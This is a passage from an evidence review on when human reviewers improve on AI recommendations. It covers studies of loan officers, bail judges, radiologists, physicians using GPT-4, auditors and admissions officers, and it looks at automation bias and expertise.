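Across all the loans, the officers' average contribution was −0.5 percent. The median was almost exactly zero, and 52 percent of the loans did better on the officers' terms than on the AI's. Some very large losses pulled the average down.

Whether that average is positive or negative depends on which interest rate the calculation assumes. The AI suggests a rate even when it recommends refusal, and the 2025 calculation credits it with a loan at that rate, which the borrower might never have accepted. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in a revision under the same title, assumed that the company would have lent the money at the previous month's average rate. On the same loans, the officers' average contribution became +0.2 percent, and their contribution was positive on 57 percent of the loans.

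The newer assumption is more realistic, but both versions assume that the AI's hypothetical loan would have defaulted whenever the real one did. If the AI recommended refusal and the borrower then defaulted, following the AI would have avoided the default. The calculation counts only the reduction in lending, which probably overstates the officers' contribution. It is therefore still unclear whether the officers made the company more profitable.

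The study is more informative about which loans the officers improved. Officers had to justify their decisions in writing, and Chen and colleagues coded these justifications. Liu (2026), discussing the paper, notes that earlier researchers usually had to infer soft information from proxies such as the distance between lender and borrower. The table gives the 2025 results, comparing loans that have each feature with loans that don't.

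| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution (percentage points of the amount lent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Family members will support the borrower | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Officer writes a long comment | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Officer describes suppliers or customers | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
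| **Personal ties and sales targets** | | |
| Officer and borrower share a home province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Rate no higher than the colleague handling the application suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Last working hour on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| **Cognitive limits** | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
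| Half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.24 |

One officer noted that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another wrote that a client with a pending court case was the plaintiff. A lawsuit normally counts against a borrower, but much less if the borrower is the one suing.

Such facts helped most when the officer overrode a refusal. Explaining a lawsuit went with a gain of 1.1 points on loans the AI recommended refusing and a statistically insignificant 0.2 on the others. We would expect this if the explanation supplied information the AI lacked. But a shared home province went with a larger loss on overrides (1.6 points) than on other loans (a statistically insignificant 0.5). An officer from the borrower's province may know more about the borrower and also have more reason to be lenient. If an officer set a rate no higher than the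 colleague handling the application suggested, Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of a tie between the two. Such rates went with a smaller loss on overrides (0.7 points) than on other loans (1.4).

The company deliberately put its loan officers under sales pressure. Those who approved more loans were likely to earn larger bonuses, and the company displayed everyone's progress live on a large screen in the meeting room.

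Chen and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which divide a statistical model's explanatory power among its factors. Soft information accounted for 9 percent, ties and targets for 18 percent, and cognitive limits for 33 percent. Almost all of the 33 percent comes from one factor, whether the borrower had loans elsewhere. The 2025 version treats loans elsewhere as a sign of a complicated case, while the 2026 version treats this factor as a sign of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that the AI is better at such cases. The whole model explains only about 3 percent of the variation in officers' contributions, so most of the difference between good and bad decisions remains unexplained.

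The gains from soft information are also smaller in the 2026 version, between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Three of the five are no longer statistically significant if the researchers assume that a higher limit does not lead people to borrow more.

Until 1 July 2024, the number of approvals was a critical target in the company's evaluation of officers. From that date, the company gave equal weight to the default rate on each officer's loans from the previous 12 months. In the 2025 analysis, the gain associated with family support rose from 0.4 to 1.3 points, and the loss associated with a shared home province shrank from 1.6 to 0.4 points. But the loss on borrowers with other loans doubled to 2.0 points, and officers who fell behind their colleagues did worse than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that attending to quality made the job more tiring. No group of officers stayed on the old policy,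 so other changes during the year could also explain these shifts.

These results cover only loans that the officers approved. Applicants whom the AI recommended but an officer refused do not appear in the data, so the study cannot show how many bad loans the officers prevented or how many good customers they turned away.

### Which borrowers benefit from human judgement

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. The firms used a platform whose model scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. In December 2018, half of them got a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect their own expertise and private information. The other firms had no slider, although many could still depart from the recommendation to some extent. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with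 less. It has no group in which the model decided alone.

Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13 percent more among the firms with the slider. The improvement came mainly from private companies that had no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for publicly listed customers or for private ones with a social media account.

Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, firms with the slider ended up with worse payment records. That may have been deliberate, because their sales orders also grew much faster. As in child protection, a decision that looks like an error by the AI's measure may serve an aim the measure leaves out.

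Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers did not register the subgroups in advance. Companies without social media accounts may also differ in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if discretion helps by adding private information, because the model had the least information about these customers.

### Wrong inputs

A reviewer can also help by noticing that the AI has used bad data. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the child-protection tool to show call screeners some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

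The screeners had the allegation and the family's records, so they could probably see that some miscalculated scores did not fit the case. A correctly calculated score can also be a poor guide to a particular child, and those cases may be harder to spot.

Human review at LendingClub, an American online lender, may have worked in a similar way. The platform selected some borrowers at random for verification, which let staff review the interest rate the algorithm had set. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles between 2007 and 2020. Verified borrowers paid higher rates, and the human adjustments helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted.

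A higher rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from borrowers' existing risk, and concluded that staff had mainly detected existing risk. They also think some of the increase was due to caution.

Woo and colleagues attribute the staff's success to processing the same information differently from the algorithm. If they are right, reviewers do not always need information that the algorithm lacks. But verification normally means checking a borrower's claims, for example about income, and someone who finds a false claim has learned something new. Matching borrowers on their recorded profiles cannot rule out that the staff did better because of what they learned this way.

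People can sometimes spot an error from the AI's output alone. In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators could override an already accurate algorithm. Their overrides were much more likely to help when the algorithm's stated reasons seemed inconsistent with each other. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

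### When conditions change

An accurate input can still mislead a model when it no longer means what it meant in the training data. During the pandemic, American credit scores rose as lenders let people postpone payments and the government sent out money, although borrowers had not become safer. *Models behaving badly*, published in the Review of Finance, calls this kind of weakness *model risk*, the risk that a model does not suit new conditions.

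*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares car loans approved by software with those approved by human underwriters. Lenders usually send different kinds of borrower to each, so Khoei looked for credit scores at which the lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen suddenly became more likely to use software. The likelihood jumped by between 16 and 24 percentage points at those scores, and borrowers just above and just below them were otherwise similar.

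Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting led to similar default rates. Afterwards, the automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. The human underwriters had started to make smaller loans for shorter periods. Khoei argues that they discounted the inflated credit scores and anticipated layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer data.

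A gap of 14.3 points is very large for borrowers with fairly good credit, and it applies only near those scores. Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods and found a gap of 2.6 points after three years, which is probably a better guide to the wider market. Automated loans became relatively more expensive during the pandemic, which could have caused some of the defaults.

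The study compares two ways of making a decision, so it does not measure overrides. An underwriter who saw a confident AI recommendation to approve might have reacted more slowly to the pandemic.

### Reports about children

Grimon and Mills tested a Colorado county's risk score in a randomised trial that covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Social workers could look up the score for some households and decided without it, as before, for the rest.

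Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county investigated about the same share of families in both groups. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29 percent. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. That is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, so the result is encouraging but not overwhelming.

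The trial shows that the score helped the workers, which is augmentation. It could not directly test whether the workers improved on the score, because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a group would have fared. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that a rule forcing them to investigate high-scoring families would not have helped.

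The workers had heard the current allegation, and the score summarized the family's history, which saved them from piecing it together. The teams' notes suggest that with the score available, the workers paid more attention to who was in the family and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were concentrated in the more complex cases. Workers also knew what went into the score, so they had a fair idea of what it left out.

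### Judges who override

Bail judges can also learn things that a risk tool does not record, but most judges in one large mid-Atlantic US city used this information badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges there, who receive a recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often override it.

A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, say, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

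The judge had detained some of those defendants, so their outcomes were missing, as in the Dane County bail trial. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants whom other judges had released.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides no better than random.

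The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To see what private information contributed, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded data. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so whatever they took from outside the data made their decisions more accurate. The worse judges did less well than their imitation, so they would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits to the recorded data alone.

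In a survey, the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

A court would struggle to identify the better judges without an analysis like this one, because they had about as much experience as the others and similar political affiliations, although fewer had worked in law enforcement.

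### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists chest X-rays to read and varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's predictions. The AI had only the X-ray but was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions made no difference on average, because they improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. This is surprising, since a radiologist with the history and a good prediction should do better than one with the history alone.

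Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes radiologists made when using an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent opinions, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The AI detects a faint pattern that the radiologist missed, and this pattern is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by nine makes them even, so the radiologist should now put the chance at 50 percent. A radiologist who partly neglects the AI's evidence might treat the pattern as only three times as common, multiply the odds by three, and put the chance at 25 percent.

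Suppose instead that the radiologist and the AI both base their estimates on the same cloudy patch, which is six times as common with pneumonia as without it. Both estimate a 40 percent chance of pneumonia. The AI's agreement adds no evidence, because it is based on the same patch. But a radiologist who treats it as a second opinion will multiply the odds by six again and arrive at 80 percent.

Suppose the radiologist then reads in the history that the patient has no cough or fever, and that this is a third as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The correct probability of pneumonia falls to 18 percent. The radiologist who counted the patch twice still puts it at 57 percent, even after using this private information, because the double counting outweighs it.

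Telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would fix one of the two mistakes and worsen the other. They need to know what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading, which a single percentage on a screen does not show. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both. The Colorado teams had an easier task, because the score and the allegation were largely separate evidence.

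### Doctors with a language model

The AI in that experiment could not read the clinical history, but a language model can. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. The difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

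In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians harder questions about managing patients, where there is often no single right answer. This time GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points. The physicians who used it did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

Neither trial showed that physicians improved on the model's answers. But both used written cases, so the physicians and GPT-4 had the same facts. Whoever wrote each case had already examined the patient, asked the questions and left out most of what did not matter. The trials therefore measure how well physicians interpret a file without the private information they would normally have. In a clinic, a physician can see that a patient is in more pain than they admit, or ask a question that nobody had thought to ask.

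Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so a physician who only reviews the same information as the model is even less likely to improve on its answer. The trials don't show how much the physician's own examination adds when the model has all the other information, and testing that would require real patients.

### When the AI gets more of the file

The case for a human reviewer is strongest when the reviewer regularly receives important information that the AI does not, and knows that the AI lacks it. The Colorado workers had both advantages. But much of this information is unavailable to the AI only because nobody has recorded it in a form the AI can use. The county's tool lacked the current allegation because the text of new reports never reached the servers it ran on, a gap that better software could close.

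*Managers versus Machines* (2022) suggests that a model can reproduce much of a reviewer's judgement. At a commercial bank, a scorecard gave each company a preliminary credit rating, and a manager then set the final one. A machine-learning model predicted the managers' final ratings with more than 95 percent accuracy, partly from qualitative entries in the file, such as assessments of the company's management. Someone still had to make those assessments, though, and a model that copies managers' ratings also copies their mistakes.

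Costello and colleagues' results suggest that the human advantage shrinks as the AI gets more data, since discretion stopped helping once information about a private company was publicly available online. The Zhejiang results suggest that the advantage need not disappear. The AI in that study already used more than 20,000 variables, and officers still seemed to do better when they learned about a borrower's family. They got this information by asking, and a database is unlikely to record whether a borrower's son would help pay the interest.

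An AI could also interview the borrower. The loan officer's only extra knowledge would then be what borrowers will tell only a person and what someone can learn by visiting the borrower's bakery. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su (2025) registered a randomised trial that may show how useful that knowledge is. The trial gives some of a bank's loan officers an AI assistant trained on the bank's lending records, and tests whether they follow its advice when it is accurate and ignore it when it is not.

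When the AI has more data, a reviewer's private fact also has to be stronger evidence to justify overruling it. If 90 percent of the AI's refusals are correct, the fact has to be more than nine times as common among wrong refusals as among correct ones before the refusal is more likely wrong than right. If a fuller file raises that share to 98 percent, the fact has to be more than 49 times as common, and few things that a loan officer hears in half an hour are such strong evidence.

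After a sudden change in the economy, more data from before the change will not correct the model. Human underwriters can respond to news of layoffs immediately, but a lender can't retrain the model on the results until borrowers repay or default. Human reviewers keep this advantage longest where outcomes take years to appear, as they do in lending.

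## Expertise: when professional skill protects against AI errors and when it does not

A reviewer needs strong evidence to overrule an accurate AI, and an experienced professional seems more likely than a novice to have it. But "expertise" can mean at least four things, which don't always go together: skill at the task, years of experience, knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, or mere confidence in one's own ability. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who overrode the algorithm well had about as much experience as those who overrode it badly.

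### Skill and confidence in the arithmetic

A simple model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a decision has two options, and the reviewer forms a view of each case that is right with probability s, whether or not the AI is right. The reviewer overrides the AI in a share w of the cases where they disagree. Then:

catch rate: c = sw

false override rate: f = (1 − s)w

Dividing c by f cancels w and gives c/f = s/(1 − s). Skill at the task raises s, which increases the catch rate and reduces the false override rate. Confidence raises w, which increases both rates by the same factor. By the earlier condition, c/f > p/(1 − p), this reviewer improves on the AI only if s is greater than the AI's accuracy, p.

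A hypothetical radiologist would be right 85 percent of the time alone and overrides the AI in half of their disagreements. She corrects 42.5 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 7.5 percent of its correct answers. An equally skilled but more confident colleague, who overrides the AI in 90 percent of disagreements, corrects 76.5 percent of its errors and wrongly overrides 13.5 percent of its correct answers. The confident colleague is more accurate than the first radiologist if the AI is right 75 percent of the time (84 percent against 80), but less accurate if the AI is right 90 percent of the time (85.5 percent against 87.5). In the second case, both would be more accurate if they accepted every AI recommendation.

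To improve on the 90-percent-accurate AI, the radiologist has to override it more readily when right than when wrong. If the radiologist overrode it in 80 percent of the disagreements where the radiologist is right and 40 percent of those where the radiologist is wrong, accuracy would rise to 91.4 percent. Knowledge of AI could help. A radiologist who knows that a tool often mistakes scars for tumours can overrule it on scars and trust it elsewhere. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably just lead the radiologist to override it more often.

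In this model, years of experience matter only because they affect skill, confidence and knowledge of the tool, and they may increase confidence more than skill. The model's catch rates are probably too high, because cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

### Reading X-rays and mammograms

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

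Among the radiologists, 28 percent rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28 percent accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17 percent rejected both and 42 percent accepted both. The radiologists therefore caught about 50 percent of the wrong diagnoses, and the other physicians about 38 percent. Both groups were far more accurate when the advice was right, by 40.1 points for the radiologists and 37.5 for the other physicians. If these are percentage points, the radiologists rejected about 10 percent of the correct diagnoses and the other physicians about 25 percent. The radiologists were thus better both at catching wrong diagnoses and at accepting correct ones, as the model predicts for skill at the task. The catch rates are somewhat inflated because Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong.

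The mammogram experiment that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, compared radiologists with different levels of experience. They sorted mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which guide what doctors do next. A supposed AI suggested the right category for the first 10 mammograms and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 percent of mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists for 81.3 percent and very experienced radiologists for 82.3 percent. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent.

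The table shows both experiments converted into the terms used here. The mammogram figures are based on the assumption that the reported rates apply to the set of 40.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate | c/f | c/f needed to raise accuracy | Accuracy of the advice alone, and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: radiologists | 50% | 10% | 5.3 | 3 | 75% and 80% |
| X-rays: internal and emergency physicians | 38% | 25% | 1.5 | 3 | 75% and 66% |
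| Mammograms: inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 70% and 62% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 70% and 64% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 70% and 71% |

More experienced mammogram readers corrected far more of the AI's wrong suggestions than less experienced readers did, but they rejected right suggestions at nearly the same rate. Even the very experienced readers improved on the AI's advice by only about one point. That group had just five readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced readers were no more likely to correct a wrong suggestion than to reject a right one.

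A real product would make fewer errors than this supposed AI, and its first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged the readers to trust it. The study also compared only correct and incorrect suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have misjudged without AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI and once without. The AI produced at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

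The AI falsely flagged some healthy places in the arteries. Without its help, readers at all three levels of experience rated 60 to 63 percent of these places as certainly clear. When they saw the AI's flags, that share fell to 23.3 percent among inexperienced readers and 46.7 percent among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63.3 percent among very experienced readers.

The same novices benefited most when the AI was right. Their sensitivity, the share of real aneurysms they found, rose from 69 to 100 percent, while very experienced readers were already at 94 percent. There were only three readers at each level, so individual differences could explain much of this. But a follow-up to the chest X-ray experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, also found that correct advice helped the less specialised physicians. Radiologists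 were already accurate on most cases, so they had little room to improve. A hospital that looks only at the average gain from AI may therefore see the largest gain among the staff who are worst at catching the AI's errors.

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists with more experience were more accurate overall, but neither years of practice nor self-reported knowledge of AI significantly predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice. Some physicians with high overall accuracy accepted every wrong diagnosis they saw.

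Clinicians who read an image correctly can still make the wrong decision by following an AI error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, some classified a breast image correctly despite a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4 percent of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate.

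Skill may also decline as people use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a colonoscopy study that measured how often doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after the doctors began using AI routinely in other procedures. This was a single before-and-after study, so other changes could explain the fall. If the effect is real, a reviewer whose skill protected patients when the hospital bought the software may protect them less a few years later.

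### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Teaching reviewers about AI is an obvious response. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For 22 physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 received recommendations without planted errors. About 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

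According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1 and 90.5 percent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

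These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the unadjusted drop on the three cases with errors was about 23 points overall and 29 points for the top diagnosis, which is a large effect given that reading the advice was optional.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note may also do worse. The trial can't separate automation bias from the ordinary effect of bad advice, because everyone in it received recommendations from the same AI.

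Two control groups who believed that a human colleague had written the advice would settle whether the effect is specific to machines. One group would receive the same planted errors in the same words, and the other would receive the error-free advice. If errors lowered scores by 14 points whether people attributed the advice to the AI or to the colleague, there would be no sign of a bias specific to machines. If errors lowered scores by 14 points when attributed to the AI and by 5 when attributed to the colleague, the extra 9 points would be automation bias.

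Gaube and colleagues had used this design with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and the rest from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both names, with no significant difference between them. The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not change their accuracy.

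This supports the objection, but the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It included 276 wrong recommendations to radiologists and 254 to other physicians, but detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in catch rates takes about 770. A short diagnosis in 2021 may also be less persuasive than a language model's fluent reasoning.

The planted errors did harm whether or not a colleague's errors would have done as much. But if errors from colleagues mislead physicians just as much, a hospital that gives its physicians a course about AI addresses only part of the problem, and replacing a colleague's second opinion with a more accurate AI could still help patients.

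The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Physicians without the training might have lost more than 14 points, or the same number. Two related trials, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (60 participants) and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (72 participants), don't provide that comparison either, because all their participants had AI training. Qazi and colleagues did establish that such a course does not make physicians immune to plausible errors.

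### People who think they are experts

Confidence is easier to study separately from skill, because researchers can ask people to rate their own ability and then measure it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an online personal finance experiment with 455 people. They classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest as experts, whatever their profession.

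The experiment tested *AI abstention*, in which an AI declines to advise on some decisions. Participants made eight decisions on topics such as credit cards and retirement plans. For each one, they answered, saw any advice from the AI, and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. For the other, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers told this group that the AI advised only when its input would be useful, but they picked the two decisions at random.

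Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Self-rated experts who had seen the AI abstain were more receptive to this advice because of it. They switched to the AI's option in 53.3 percent of cases, compared with 38.2 percent for self-rated experts who had received advice every time. Among the other participants, the rate was 68.1 percent for those who had seen the AI abstain and 73.4 percent for those who had not, a small difference that could be due to chance.

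Wolczynski and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own skill predicted how they would respond to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

Every decision had two good options, and whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended one of them, so rejecting the advice was a mistake only if the person's first answer was bad. In those cases, acceptance among self-rated experts who always received advice fell from 56.7 to 41.4 percent as the experiment went on. Among self-rated experts who saw the AI abstain, it went from 60.6 to 67.2 percent.

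Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Self-rated experts who saw the AI abstain found the task less demanding, perhaps because they had fewer disagreements to resolve. But the researchers estimate that the lower demand accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point rise, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

The experiment could not measure catch rates because the AI never gave bad advice. Abstention made confident people less likely to override the AI, and in the simple model a lower w reduces both rates, so the same people might also have accepted more wrong advice if the AI had given any. A bank that wants its senior staff to listen to an AI more often should check this before adopting abstention, especially since staff may assume that an AI that sometimes abstains is right whenever it gives advice.

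### Auditors and an estimate they cannot verify

Auditors check a company's accounts, including estimates that have no exact right answer. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors treat evidence differently when it comes from an AI. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms, with about four years of experience on average.

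Participants played the lead auditor of a fictional bank, which had estimated how much it would lose on its loans. Evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the bank had set aside too little and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some participants read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others read that it came from the firm's AI system. The reports were otherwise identical. In some versions, the bank had valued the property securing its loans by applying detailed market data uniformly, and in others it had relied on its staff's judgement.

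The auditors discounted the AI's evidence only when the bank's case looked solid because it had used market data. They then proposed an average adjustment of $11.2 million if the contrary evidence came from the AI, compared with $19.8 million if it came from human specialists. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgement, the adjustments were $19.9 million for the AI and $22.1 million for the specialists, a difference that could be due to chance.

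The bank's case was weaker than it looked because, of the three property price indices the audit firm had examined, the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. A loan-loss estimate has no known right answer, so nobody can say exactly how large the adjustment should have been. But the same evidence should carry the same weight whoever produced it, and a company that wants to inflate its earnings would benefit from auditors who disregard their firm's AI.

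The finding that the bank's method matters is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misremembered details of the case. With those people included, the one-sided p-value for this interaction rises from 0.02 to 0.16. The gap between AI and human evidence when the bank used market data is much clearer in the final sample.

These auditors were professionals, but valuing property is a different skill from auditing, and auditors often have to rely on specialists for it. *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors use the source of evidence as a shortcut for judging it, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence itself. How the firm describes its AI can also matter. In a later study by Commerford and Jenny Ulla, the description of an algorithm's ability to adapt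 influenced how far people relied on it (Gies College of Business, 2025).

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also thought less of advice from an AI, but they followed it as often as advice from a colleague. The auditors acted on their doubts, possibly because they could not examine the properties, whereas the radiologists had the X-ray. Another possible reason is that the auditors could fall back on the client's estimate, while the radiologists had only one piece of advice.

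### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

Two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which is a problem if the decision depends on which model an institution happened to choose. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this arbitrary variation affects experienced reviewers' judgments at a selective American university. Of the settings in these studies, this one is the closest to a public agency making decisions about individuals.

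The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. They used the same method for both but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

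About 4.4 percent of applicants with conflicting scores got in when officers saw the higher score, compared with 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. If officers had followed the scores closely, the difference would have been clear, but at 0.42 percentage points it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

The result rules out effects much larger than one percentage point, but places are so scarce that a one-point increase would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that the officers did not follow the scores mechanically, but the choice of model may still have affected some applicants.

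The experiment also doesn't show that the officers' expertise protected applicants. As Lee and colleagues point out, officers may have recognised that small differences between scores meant little, or they may have given the scores little weight at all. An officer who never looked at the score would pass this test, but would also learn nothing from an accurate score. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and the officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked. Inexperienced readers in the same position might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include any.

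### Whether the expert can check the answer

Professional expertise may protect against AI errors mainly when the expert can check the answer. This may explain why expertise helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, while auditors discounted evidence that their own firm had approved. A radiologist can re-examine the scan. An audit senior cannot revalue a bank's property portfolio, so the source of the estimate matters more. An admissions officer can check the facts in an application but has no correct decision to compare with the score.

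Whether someone can check an answer depends partly on their skill. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice was particularly damaging in two cases where the disease was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, places that readers often overlook. The evidence was in the image, but only a reader who knew where to look was likely to find it.

However, being able to check an AI's answer does not ensure that a reviewer will catch its errors. The very experienced mammogram readers had the whole image, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The physicians in Pakistan could have checked the AI's reasoning against the full text of each case and their usual resources, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Even a capable reviewer may see no obvious reason to look further when an answer is plausible.

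None of these researchers varied whether the reviewer could check the answer, so other differences between the jobs could explain the pattern. Researchers could test this directly by giving audit seniors and valuation specialists the same wrong AI estimate, with and without the property appraisals behind it. If the specialists caught the error more often than the seniors only when they had the appraisals, that would be good evidence that expertise helps by enabling reviewers to check the answer. If they caught it more often either way, they would probably be relying on something else, such as a sense of which figures are plausible.

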